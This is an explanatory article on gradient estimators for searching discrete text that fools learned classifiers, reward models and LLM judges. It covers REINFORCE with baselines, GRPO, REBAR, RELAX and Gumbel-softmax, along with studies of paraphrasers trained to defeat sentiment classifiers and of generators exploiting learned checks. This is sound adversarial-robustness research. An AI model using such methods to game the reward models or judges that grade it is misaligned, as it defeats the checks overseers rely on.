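# Gradient estimators for optimising discrete text against a learned classifier or judge

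## Why can't gradient descent edit a text directly?

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that takes a text and returns a score. Spam filters are evaluators, and so are sentiment classifiers, which estimate how likely a film review is to be positive. Companies that build language models also use reward models, which are trained on human preferences to grade a model's answers, and judges, which are language models instructed to grade a text. All of these evaluators make mistakes, and one way to find the mistakes is by optimisation. We define a number, called the loss, that is low when the evaluator makes the error in question, then search for the text with the lowest loss.

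Gradient descent works well on images because an image is a grid of real numbers. Calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change to all the pixels lowers the loss fastest, and the search takes a small step that way, recomputes the direction and repeats. Text can't be changed by a tiny amount, because no word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "great". This makes text classifiers harder to attack. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) noted in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that attacks on image classifiers could routinely push accuracy to zero, while the strongest earlier attack on a news-topic classifier still left it right 10.6% of the time. Gradient estimators are techniques for finding a usable direction even though text can't be changed in small steps.

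### From words to numbers

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to recover a model's input from its output, gives vocabulary sizes of 50,257 for GPT-2 and 151,936 for Qwen-2.5. Each position in the text corresponds to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get the token's embedding, a list of real numbers (768 of them in the small GPT-2), and all the arithmetic after that step is smooth.

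A sentiment classifier computes two raw scores, called logits, one for "positive" and one for "negative". The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a review negative, and we want a version that it labels positive. A suitable loss, which Guo and colleagues use, is the "negative" logit minus the "positive" logit plus a margin, with a minimum of zero. The loss reaches zero once the "positive" logit exceeds the "negative" logit by the margin.

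A low loss doesn't necessarily mean the classifier has made an error, because the edit may have changed the correct label. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie", which should change the label. The search therefore has to change the score while preserving the meaning. To do this, Guo and colleagues add two penalties to the loss, one for text that is improbable under a language model and one for departing from the original meaning. Both penalties are differentiable in the same way as the classifier, so adding them doesn't change the difficulty of optimising discrete text.

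### A derivative that leads to no token

Embeddings are real numbers, so the derivative of the loss with respect to an embedding does exist, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every position. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, took this route with the IMDB collection of film reviews, precisely because a one-hot vector allows no infinitesimal change. They computed the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct label and moved the embeddings a fixed distance ε against it:

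r = −ε · g / ‖g‖

Miyato and colleagues' model used 256 numbers per word, and an average review has 239 words, so a single step shifts about 61,000 numbers, each by a little. This is an efficient way to make the classifier perform worse. But the shifted vectors are not the embeddings of any words, so no one could type a review that produces them. Miyato and colleagues accepted this and used the perturbations only to train a steadier classifier. They did not propose the method as a defence against an adversary.

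Rounding the optimised vectors to the nearest real tokens can undo the optimisation. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) defines this rounding as picking, at each position, the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with the optimised vector; other work uses Euclidean distance. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rounded an optimised embedding to its nearest token in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, the loss typically returned to its level before the optimisation, because the rounding moved the vector too far to preserve the effect.

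Fifty thousand token embeddings leave nearly all of a space of several hundred dimensions empty. A short step from a token therefore rounds back to the same token, and after a long step the nearest token may have little in common with the point that the search found. Distance between embeddings is also a poor guide to how the evaluator will respond. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline sentiment classifier, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" because the two adjectives go with the same nouns, even though they express opposite sentiments.

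*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) restricts each perturbation to a weighted sum of directions from the present word towards other real words, using only the ten nearest words to save computation. The weights suggest a replacement word, which makes the perturbation readable. But a sum of several directions still ends between words, so the evaluator may respond differently to the suggested word than to the perturbed vector.

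### Moving probabilities instead of words

There is a cleaner way out, which is to leave the text alone and adjust a probability distribution over texts. Guo and colleagues set up a matrix θ with one row for each position and one column for each token. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, and drawing one token per position, independently, produces a text. The entries of θ are ordinary real numbers and can change by as little as one likes. Write f(x) for the loss of text x and P(x; θ) for its probability. The quantity to minimise is the expected loss,

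F(θ) = Σ P(x; θ) · f(x), with the sum over all texts x.

Nothing is lost in the restatement. F is an average of losses of real texts, so it can never fall below the loss of the best one, and it comes as close to that as desired when nearly all the probability sits on that text. F is also smooth in θ, even though f has values only at separate points. Its exact gradient is

∇F(θ) = Σ f(x) · ∇P(x; θ).

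With softmax probabilities this simplifies. Let πᵢⱼ be the probability of token j at position i, and let Fᵢⱼ be the average loss of those texts that have token j there. Then

∂F/∂θᵢⱼ = πᵢⱼ · (Fᵢⱼ − F).

Gradient descent raises a token's probability at a given position if texts with that token there score better than average, and lowers it if they score worse. Computing this update requires the evaluator's score on every possible discrete text, but not the evaluator's derivative.

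With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions, the sum runs over 50,000²⁰ texts, or about 10⁹⁴, which is far too many to evaluate. Even for a single position, the exact gradient requires one evaluation of f per token, which Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, consider impractical when f is a neural network. Skapars and colleagues consider brute force feasible only for one-token inputs; GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs.

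A simpler approach is to start from one text and test every change of a single token. Choosing one edit this way takes 20 × 49,999 evaluations, or about a million, which is about 17 minutes at a thousand evaluations a second. Ebrahimi and colleagues calculate that a beam search, which carries several partly edited texts forward at once, needs a number of evaluations equal to the number of texts kept × the number of edits × the text length × the vocabulary size. Keeping ten texts and making five edits would take about fifty million evaluations. Practical methods therefore have to estimate the gradient, or some substitute for it, from far fewer evaluations.

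### The two-token example

*REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) uses a test problem small enough to solve by hand. In terms of text, there is one position and a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1. Let x be the weight on token 1, so that x is 0 or 1 for a real token, and let the loss be (x − 0.45)². Token 0 has a loss of 0.2025 and token 1 has a loss of 0.3025, so token 0 is the right answer, with a loss 0.1 lower.

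A single parameter θ sets the probability p of token 1 through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is what softmax amounts to with two options. The expected loss is

F = 0.2025 · (1 − p) + 0.3025 · p = 0.2025 + 0.1p.

The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the true gradient is 0.1 · p(1 − p), which equals 0.025 at p = 0.5. The gradient is positive whenever 0 < p < 1, so descent keeps lowering θ, p shrinks towards zero, and the search settles on token 0.

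Differentiating through the random draw gives a gradient of zero instead of the correct 0.025. To draw a token, a computer picks u uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs token 1 if u is below p. For almost every u, a very small change in θ leaves the token and the loss unchanged, so the derivative is exactly zero, and so is its average over many draws. The true gradient comes entirely from the rare values of u right at the boundary, where the loss jumps by 0.1, and differentiating each draw separately misses these jumps. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) shows that this failure is general, because any function that turns continuous noise into discrete tokens is flat almost everywhere, with sudden steps.

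In the example, the formula (x − 0.45)² also has values between the two tokens, and its lowest point, x = 0.45, is not a token. A straight line from 0.2025 to 0.3025 would match the formula at both tokens but have no minimum between them. Gourevitch and colleagues point out that, for evaluators in general, the true gradient depends only on the scores of real texts, but many estimators differentiate some continuation of the score into the space between texts. Two continuations can agree on every text and still have different gradients. A neural evaluator's continuation is whatever the network computes for vectors that never occurred in its training, so there is no particular reason for it to be informative about words.

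### What makes an estimate good

An estimator uses random draws, so it returns a different number each time. Its bias is the difference between its average and the true gradient. Its variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around their own average. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true gradient, combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

In their survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) add computational cost as a third criterion for comparing estimators. They prefer unbiased estimators because standard theory then guarantees that the optimisation converges, though not generally to the best text. Low variance matters because it allows larger, and therefore fewer, steps.

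Some invented numbers for the two-token example at p = 0.5 show how bias and variance trade off. Suppose one estimator returns 0.125 or −0.075 with equal chance. Its average equals the true gradient, 0.025, so it has no bias, but its variance is 0.01 and half of its steps go the wrong way. A second estimator always returns 0.02, so it has a bias of −0.005, no variance, and a mean squared error of 0.000025. The first estimator would have to average 400 draws to match that error, so in this example a small bias is worth accepting for the lower variance.

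But suppose a third estimator always returns −0.02. Its mean squared error is about 0.002, a fifth of the first one's, yet it pushes the search towards token 1 at every step. Taking more samples reduces variance but not bias, so if the bias is large enough to flip the gradient's sign, the search will keep moving towards the wrong token. A small mean squared error is therefore reassuring only when it is small compared with the gradient itself.

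Measuring an estimator's bias requires a problem whose exact gradient is known. Wang and Bui computed the exact gradient for a small model with discrete internal variables, drew 1,024 estimates at fixed parameters, and measured the cosine of the angle between the exact gradient and the average estimate. The cosine detects errors in the average estimate's direction but not in its length. Computing the exact gradient is infeasible for a full-sized text evaluator, so the evidence has to come from the losses of the final texts that the search produces.

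### One text or a generator of texts

In Guo and colleagues' method, θ belongs to a single text and has one row per position. It is initialised afresh for each review and is no longer needed once the method finds a misclassified version. The same mathematics also applies when θ is the weights of a language model that writes texts. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) trains a four-billion-parameter model to continue film reviews so that a sentiment reward model scores them as positive. In that task, each token depends on the tokens before it, the same weights must work for thousands of different openings, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

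Training a text generator and optimising a single text both minimise an expected loss over discrete tokens, so the same estimators apply. But a generator has to do well on average over new openings, whereas a search for an evaluator's mistakes needs only one good text and can fail many times before finding it. An estimator that works best for training generators is therefore worth trying on single texts, but that result is only weak evidence that it will do well there.

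### What the searcher has access to

The choice of method depends first on access to the evaluator. With its weights, one can run a backward pass to obtain gradients with respect to embeddings or one-hot vectors. A searcher without the weights may still get a numerical score, such as a probability or a reward, for any text submitted. The least informative output is a bare label, such as "spam" or "not spam", because nearly every small edit leaves it unchanged and the searcher can't tell whether the edit helped. A judge that gives whole marks out of ten provides more information than a label but less than a finer-grained score. Guo and colleagues observe that most earlier attacks without gradients needed numerical scores. They instead optimise against a model whose gradients they have, then try the resulting texts on the target model, which need only return labels.

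Gradient access helps little if the loss is too coarse to distinguish a near miss from a bad guess. In their input-recovery experiments, Skapars and colleagues used gradients throughout but varied how much of the model's output the search could compare against. The hidden inputs were random strings of up to three tokens. Given one output token as text only, the search recovered 0.7% of them exactly; given the logits of the whole vocabulary at that position, it recovered 99.9%. With a hundred output tokens, the figures were 16.7% and 94.1%.

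These limits leave three ways to proceed. The first uses only scores, either by sampling texts and shifting probability towards the better ones, as the score-function estimator does, or by searching through trial and error without gradients. The second smooths the input, either with a relaxation such as Gumbel-softmax, which feeds the evaluator weighted mixtures of tokens, or with the straight-through estimator, which feeds it real tokens but uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in. *VGAS* (2026), a paper on steering text-generating models with rewards, chooses between the straight-through and score-function estimators according to whether the reward is differentiable. The straight-through estimator requires a differentiable reward and is biased, while the score-function estimator works with a black-box reward but has higher variance. The third linearises around the current text. One backward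 pass gives a coordinate gradient, which estimates how the loss would change under each of the million single-token swaps, so only the most promising swaps need to be checked with the evaluator.

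## How can scores alone give a gradient?

The exact gradient of the expected loss, Σ f(x) · ∇P(x; θ), is a sum over every possible text. Random sampling can estimate such a sum if it is first rewritten as an average over texts drawn from P. The rule for differentiating a logarithm does the rewriting. Since ∇log P = ∇P / P, it follows that ∇P = P · ∇log P, and therefore

∇F(θ) = Σ P(x; θ) · f(x) · ∇log P(x; θ).

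The right-hand side is the average of f(x) · ∇log P(x; θ) over texts drawn from P. The score-function estimator is this product for a single draw: pick a text at random, get its loss from the evaluator, and multiply the loss by the gradient of the text's log-probability. Its average equals the true gradient, so it has no bias. The proof needs only two conditions. The derivative of a sum must equal the sum of the derivatives, which always holds for a finite set of texts, and no text may have a probability of exactly zero, which softmax guarantees. (Statisticians call ∇log P the "score", which is where the name comes from. It has nothing to do with the evaluator's score.)

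The method needs only the value of the loss from the evaluator, because the searcher differentiates their own distribution P instead. It therefore works on a judge behind a paid interface as well as on a model with public weights. The derivative of log P with respect to θᵢⱼ is simply 1 − πᵢⱼ if the draw put token j at position i, and −πᵢⱼ otherwise.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general result for networks that choose their outputs at random and receive a reward. He called the family of methods REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a reference value, and the characteristic eligibility is ∇log P. Maximising a reward is equivalent to minimising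 a loss equal to the negative reward.

In the two-token example at p = 0.5, the derivative of log P with respect to θ is 0.5 when the draw gives token 1 and −0.5 when it gives token 0. The estimator therefore returns 0.3025 × 0.5 = 0.15125 or 0.2025 × (−0.5) = −0.10125, with equal chance. The average is 0.025, which is the correct gradient, but the standard deviation is 0.126, about five times as large. Half of the steps go the wrong way, because descent makes token 0, the better token, less likely whenever it is drawn. Both losses are positive, so every step lowers the probability of the token drawn. The search makes progress only because the steps that lower token 1's probability are larger.

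### Baselines

The remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from the loss before multiplying. This changes the average estimate by

−b · Σ P · ∇log P = −b · Σ ∇P = −b · ∇(Σ P) = −b · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities add up to one whatever θ is. A constant baseline therefore adds no bias. Neither does one that depends on θ, on earlier samples or on the review under attack, as long as it doesn't depend on the text being drawn.

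The mean loss in the example is 0.2525. Subtracting it from each loss gives (0.3025 − 0.2525) × 0.5 = 0.025 for token 1 and (0.2025 − 0.2525) × (−0.5) = 0.025 for token 0. Both draws now give the exact gradient, so the variance is zero.

That perfect result depends on p being 0.5. At any other p, the two estimates agree only if b equals 0.3025 · (1 − p) + 0.2025 · p, which is the mean loss with the two probabilities swapped. At p = 0.1 this ideal baseline is 0.2925 and the mean loss is 0.2125, but using the mean still cuts the standard deviation from 0.088 to 0.024. Williams noted that the variance-minimising baseline is generally not the mean reward and is harder to estimate, and that in simulations it had sped up learning only slightly. He also noted that with two possible outputs, any baseline between the two rewards makes every step increase the probability of the better one.

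The mean loss isn't known in advance, but a running average of past losses is an adequate substitute and needs no extra evaluations. This average lags behind the true mean when θ changes quickly, which adds variance but no bias.

### Using samples as each other's baseline

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, draw several samples at once and use the others to supply each sample's baseline. In the leave-one-out version, the baseline for a text is the average loss of the other texts in the batch. The draws are independent, so the baseline doesn't depend on the text it applies to, and the estimate stays unbiased. With two samples, x₁ and x₂, it simplifies to

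½ · (f(x₁) − f(x₂)) · (∇log P(x₁) − ∇log P(x₂)).

In the two-token example, the two draws match half the time, and the estimate is then zero. Otherwise it is ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05, so no pair of draws produces a step in the wrong direction. The estimate has a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.025, compared with a standard deviation of 0.089 for the average of two draws without a baseline.

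A matching pair of samples wastes both evaluations. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), by the same three researchers, derives an unbiased estimator from samples that are never duplicates. With only two possible tokens, this method would always evaluate both losses and could compute the gradient exactly. For a 20-token text, duplicates are rare at the start of a search and become common once the distribution has concentrated on a few texts.

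Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning often use a close relative of leave-one-out. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe the widely used GRPO method, which generates a group of G answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. That mean includes the answer itself, so it isn't independent of the draw. The effect on the average is easy to work out, since

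f(xₖ) − group mean = (G − 1)/G · (f(xₖ) − mean of the others).

With G samples, the expected estimate is the true gradient multiplied by (G − 1)/G, which is a half for two samples and about 0.94 for sixteen. This scaling does not change its direction, and a larger step size compensates for the smaller magnitude.

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can change the direction of the gradient estimate. With two samples, the division leaves only the sign of the difference in loss. Suppose token B at some position always gives a loss of 1. Token A gives 1.01 in nine texts out of ten, and 0 in the tenth, where it has the right neighbours. Token A has the lower mean loss, 0.909, so the true gradient favours it. But A has the higher loss in nine of every ten comparisons with B, so the normalised estimate favours B, which is a drawback when searching for an evaluator's rare mistakes.

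The distortion shrinks in larger groups, because their standard deviation varies little between draws and dividing by a constant only changes the step size. It persists when a generator has to handle many inputs, because each input has its own standard deviation and the division gives extra weight to inputs whose scores differ little. Xu and Ding instead divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of different prompts. They also replace the group mean with a running estimate for each prompt, taken before the current sample updates it so that it stays independent of that sample. Their method scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than GRPO with an eight-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks.

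### Longer texts, noisier estimates

A text has many positions but only one loss. To see what this does to the variance, take a text made of L independent copies of the two-token example, each at p = 0.5, and let the loss be the sum of the L separate losses. With the mean total loss as the baseline, the estimate for any one position is

0.025 + (±0.5) × (the deviation of the other L − 1 losses from their mean).

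The second term has mean zero, because the other positions' tokens are independent of this one's. But each of the other losses deviates by 0.05 in either direction, so the term has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.05 × √(L − 1) = 0.025 · √(L − 1). For 20 positions this is 0.109, more than four times the gradient, and for 101 positions it is 0.25, ten times the gradient. Averaging over L − 1 draws reduces the noise to the size of the gradient. Without any baseline, the standard deviation at 20 positions would be about 2.5, a hundred times the gradient.

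A single baseline can't remove this noise, because it comes from the tokens that happened to be sampled elsewhere in the text. Zhao, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the same difficulty in general terms in *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-box Feedback*: one number has to account for every choice, so the credit gets noisier and coarser as the number of choices grows. Williams found the sequence version of REINFORCE especially slow, and attributed this to spreading credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps.

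Replacing the total loss at position i with the average loss of texts that have the drawn token there would greatly reduce the noise, because each position would receive credit only for its own token. Measuring those averages directly takes at least one evaluation per token per position, which is far too many. Instead, one can fit a model to predict the averages from past evaluations and use its predictions as a baseline that varies by token. This baseline depends on the draw, so its average contribution is no longer zero and has to be added back. That requires running the predictor on every token, but no further calls to the evaluator.

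Even a perfect predictor may leave avoidable noise. Zhao and colleagues give an example with two coin flips that share one parameter, where the loss is 1 only if both flips come up 1. The true gradient is 0.25. With perfect predictions, the estimate still has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which a small unbiased correction reduces to zero. The noise remains because the two flips' estimates are added together in the same parameter, and reducing the variance of each one separately doesn't minimise the variance of their sum. This matters for a generator, which uses the same weights at every position. It doesn't arise when a search optimises one text and each position has its own row of θ.

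### REBAR and RELAX

A baseline is the simplest kind of control variate, a quantity that varies with the estimate and has a known average. Subtracting the control variate removes the shared variation, and adding back its average keeps the estimate unbiased. According to Wang and Bui, an optimally scaled control variate whose correlation with the estimate is ρ reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² of its original value, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance.

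REBAR, by Tucker and colleagues, builds a control variate from a relaxation's weighted mixtures of tokens. The loss of a mixture that is nearly a real token should be close to the loss of that token, so the two should be highly correlated. For two tokens the construction has four steps:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute z = θ + log(u/(1 − u)).
2. Let the real token x be 1 if z is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. This gives token 1 with probability p, as required.
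3. Let the mixture weight s(z) be the sigmoid of z/λ. At a low temperature λ, the weight is nearly always close to 0 or 1.
4. Draw a second value, z̃, from among the values of z that would have produced the same token x.

The estimate is then

[f(x) − η · f(s(z̃))] · ∇log P(x) + η · ∇f(s(z)) − η · ∇f(s(z̃)),

where η is a scaling factor. The bracket applies the score-function estimator only to the part of the loss that the mixture fails to predict. The other two terms are ordinary derivatives, which a backward pass through the evaluator provides.

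This estimate is unbiased because it includes two expressions for the gradient of the mixture's expected loss, and they cancel on average. Differentiating the expected loss directly gives the average of ∇f(s(z)). Drawing the token first and then the mixture gives the average of f(s(z̃)) · ∇log P(x) + ∇f(s(z̃)). These averages are equal and enter the estimate with opposite signs, which leaves the average of f(x) · ∇log P(x).

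The cancellation holds at every temperature and for every η, so the search can tune both during the run to minimise variance. It also makes evaluating the network on mixtures of tokens much safer, because if the evaluator gives strange scores to mixtures, REBAR's gradient becomes noisier but still has the right direction on average. On the two-token problem, Tucker and colleagues found that all the unbiased estimators they tried reached the optimal loss, while a relaxation alone settled on a distribution that still mixed the two tokens. REBAR takes about twice as much computation per step as a plain single-sample estimator, and it needs the evaluator's weights.

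RELAX removes that last requirement. Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, replace the evaluator's response to mixtures with a small neural network c that the search trains as it goes:

[f(x) − c(z̃)] · ∇log P(x) + ∇c(z) − ∇c(z̃).

The same cancellation works for any c, however bad, so the evaluator only has to return scores for real texts. The search trains c to minimise the average squared estimate. Because c can't affect the average estimate, reducing the average square also reduces the variance. REBAR is the special case in which c is η times the evaluator's loss on the mixture.

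Grathwohl and colleagues tested RELAX on a harder version of the two-token problem, with 0.499 in place of 0.45, so that the two losses differ by 0.002. At p = 0.5 the true gradient is 0.0005, and the plain score-function estimator has a standard deviation 250 times as large. RELAX did better than both REINFORCE and REBAR on this problem. The larger experiments in the two papers mostly trained image models with layers of 200 binary variables, so they are weak evidence for how either method would handle a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. In a text search, the network c would also have to learn from the same limited number of evaluations as the search.

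### Searching for a prompt through a model's outputs

Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the score-function estimator to individual prompt tokens. They wanted to reduce a model's errors rather than expose them, but the optimisation problem is the same, which is to find a short string of tokens that minimises a loss, given only the model's outputs. The string goes in front of every input, and the loss measures how badly the model then classifies a handful of labelled examples.

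In Diao and colleagues' method, each prompt position has its own probability distribution over a list of candidates. At every step, the method samples several prompts, queries the model with each, and subtracts the average loss from each prompt's loss. It then divides the sum of the resulting gradient terms by the number of samples minus one, which makes the estimator algebraically identical to the leave-one-out estimator. They adopted this version because the plain estimator's high variance made it hard for the search to converge.

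Diao and colleagues used 50 prompt positions with 100 candidates for each, which allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts, and a budget of 8,000 queries. With the language model RoBERTa-large, their method averaged 45.8 across eleven classification datasets, compared with 36.4 for prompts written by hand and 39.2 for prompts made of worked examples. Full fine-tuning of the model's weights reached 51.5. AutoPrompt, which picks tokens using the model's gradients, scored 40.8. The scores measure performance on new examples, and Diao and colleagues attribute the gap to the gradient-based methods overfitting the few training examples. The result therefore doesn't show that score-only estimates are better than gradients. Overfitting of this kind doesn't matter in a search for an evaluator's mistakes on one text, because the result doesn't have to work on other texts.

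The same method improved GPT-3's scores, although the model was available only through a paid interface. The average score for its largest version, Davinci, rose from 44.0 with handwritten prompts to 55.0, and training and use cost about $160. Fine-tuning through the same interface scored 57.2 and cost about $420.

Two of the study's limits follow from the estimator's variance. Larger candidate lists made the optimisation unstable or caused it to diverge, so the researchers kept the list between 50 and 200 entries, chosen beforehand from phrases common in the training data. With a full vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 8,000 queries couldn't have tried most tokens even once at a given position. On two datasets, performance rose as prompts grew to 50 positions and usually fell at 75. The longer prompts caught up when more queries were allowed, as one would expect if the extra positions mainly added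 noise.

The loss did not reward natural text, and the winning prompts were readable words in a meaningless order. One that corrected the model's judgement of a sentence's grammar began "as time game second family group".

### Training a paraphraser to fool a classifier

Score-function estimates can also train a generator that rewrites any text it receives. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues outlined such a system in an ALTA workshop paper, *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022), and published the full experiments in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024). They started from a T5 language model already trained to paraphrase and rewarded it for paraphrases that lowered a sentiment classifier's confidence in the correct label. The data were short extracts from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and fragments of financial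 news.

The reward was zero unless the paraphrase passed several automatic checks. One model tested whether the paraphrase contradicted the original, a second whether its meaning was similar enough, and a third whether it was an acceptable sentence. A further penalty kept the generator's probabilities close to those of the original paraphraser. The baseline for each original text was the average reward of 48 paraphrases generated for it at the last validation round. This baseline was higher for texts that were easier to attack, so a success on a hard text counted for more.

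The training also divides each paraphrase's log-probability by its length, to avoid penalising long outputs. This is equivalent to dividing each paraphrase's net reward by its length, so the expected gradient becomes that of a different objective, which gives short paraphrases more weight. The baseline also no longer cancels exactly.

An attack counted as successful if at least one of 48 paraphrases passed the checks and changed the classifier's label. In the best configuration, training raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news. On film reviews, TextFooler, a standard word-substitution attack that used a similar number of queries per text, succeeded on 67.7%, and the strongest attack in the comparison reached 93.9% with an average of 976 queries. The 48 queries per text don't include those used in training, so the generator is efficient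 only if there are many texts to attack.

These figures also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Roth and colleagues trained each configuration three times and reported the run that did best on validation data. Results varied widely between random seeds, and the researchers suggested that a better control variate, such as RELAX, might help. In a separate experiment on classifying questions by the type of answer they call for, the success rate against a BERT classifier rose from 42.2% to 95.8%, averaged over three seeds.

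A more serious concern is that the paraphrases may often change the true label. In a small human check on financial news, only 59% of the generator's successful paraphrases kept the original's true label, compared with 50% for the strongest competing attack. In the remaining cases, the classifier's new answer may have been correct. The automatic checks are also learned models, so the generator learns to exploit their mistakes as well as the classifier's.

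*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) uses a similar design. It trains its generator with PPO, a later policy-gradient method. The reward combines the drop in the classifier's confidence with a measure of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Score-function estimates depend on differences between the scores of sampled texts. If the evaluator returns only a label and one text in a thousand succeeds in getting the wrong label, a group of 16 samples has a 98.4% chance of containing no successes. In that case all 16 losses are equal, and a leave-one-out or group baseline makes the estimate exactly zero. Dropping the baseline doesn't help, because if failures have a loss of 1, the estimate only pushes probability away from the failed texts that were sampled.

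Xu and Ding count such groups among the main inefficiencies of group-based training, and mention systems that keep sampling until a group contains both outcomes. This doesn't help a search for a single text, because the first informative sample is itself a text that the evaluator gets wrong. Random sampling has then completed the search before the gradient estimate becomes useful. A generator can still benefit, because what it learns from one success may carry over to other inputs.

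A graded loss avoids the problem if it distinguishes near misses from attempts that are far off. Diao and colleagues based theirs on the model's output probabilities. Roth and colleagues used the classifier's confidence, but set the reward to zero for any paraphrase that failed their checks. Their method could still start learning because the paraphraser, before training, already fooled the classifier on more than a tenth of the texts. If they had started from random strings, almost every sample would have failed the checks and received no reward.

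### Collapse onto one trick

A successful search ends with a distribution that produces the same text over and over. If the distribution concentrates too early, a better token may be drawn too rarely for its higher score to affect the search. In the two-token example with p at 0.99, the better token appears on average once in a hundred draws, and the true gradient is about a twenty-fifth of its value at p = 0.5.

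Rewards without a baseline make early collapse more likely. If the searcher maximises the reward 1 − f(x), which is always positive in the example, every draw makes the drawn token more probable, even if it is the worse one. A lucky run of token 1 therefore makes further draws of it more likely. Williams described this as a biased random walk with a real chance of ending at the inferior output, even though the average step always points towards the better one. A baseline between the two rewards prevents this when there are two outputs, but not necessarily when there are thousands of tokens at many positions.

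A generator collapses by learning a trick that works on many inputs. During development, Roth and colleagues' paraphraser learned to open or close sentences with "however" or "nonetheless", which softened the sentiment whatever the rest of the sentence said. It also learned to produce very short sentences. The researchers added a rule against each of these tricks. In training, the paraphraser also inserted telephone numbers, repeated phrases, and padded a review with "and and and" up to the maximum length. Samples taken after each round of training contained markedly fewer distinct word pairs as training went on. The researchers thought this was because the generator increasingly concentrated probability on a few tokens.

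The usual countermeasures change the objective. Williams reported good results on some tasks from adding a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Roth and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the original paraphraser has a similar effect. Both keep more alternatives likely enough to be sampled, but they optimise the evaluator's loss less well, so the strength of the reward or penalty is another setting to tune. Someone who needs only a single misclassified text can instead let each run collapse and start again from a different random seed.

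## What happens when tokens are replaced by weighted mixtures?

A relaxation uses the evaluator's derivative, which the score-function estimator does not use even when the searcher has the evaluator's weights and could compute it. The relaxation replaces each token with a weighted mixture of tokens, such as 70% "good" and 30% "great". Because the mixture weights are real numbers, one backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every token's weight at every position. The drawback is that the search minimises the loss of mixtures that cannot be written as text.

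### Separating the randomness from the parameters

The best-known relaxation relies on the reparametrisation trick, which rewrites a random draw as a fixed formula applied to the parameters and some independent noise. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, illustrate it with the normal distribution. A draw with mean μ and standard deviation σ can be written as μ + σZ, where Z is drawn from the standard normal distribution. Z doesn't depend on the parameters, so one can hold it fixed and differentiate the loss through the formula. Averaged over Z, the result is the true gradient. The estimate usually has low variance because each draw supplies the slope of the loss as well as its value.

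The equivalent formula for tokens is the Gumbel-max trick. Let πⱼ be the probability of token j. For each token, draw uⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the Gumbel noise gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ). Then choose the token with the largest value of log πⱼ + gⱼ. This selects token j with probability exactly πⱼ. The reason is that −log uⱼ behaves like a random waiting time, and

log πⱼ + gⱼ = −log(waiting timeⱼ / πⱼ).

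The token with the largest sum is therefore the one whose waiting time, divided by πⱼ, is shortest. The probability that a token has the shortest divided time is proportional to the rate of that time, which is πⱼ.

Choosing the largest value is still a sudden jump, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Maddison and colleagues, and independently Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the choice with a softmax. The weight on token j becomes

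xⱼ = exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/λ) / Σₖ exp((log πₖ + gₖ)/λ),

where λ is the temperature. Suppose the noisy values for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 10 they are nearly equal (0.37, 0.33 and 0.30), and at temperature 0.1 the first token has more than 99.99% of the weight. The order of the tokens is the same at every temperature, so the token with the largest weight is always an exact draw from π.

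### How a mixture enters a transformer

An evaluator can accept a mixture without any change to its network, because it already multiplies each token's one-hot vector by its embedding matrix. Multiplying the mixture weights x by the same matrix gives the weighted average of the token embeddings, Σ xⱼ · eⱼ.

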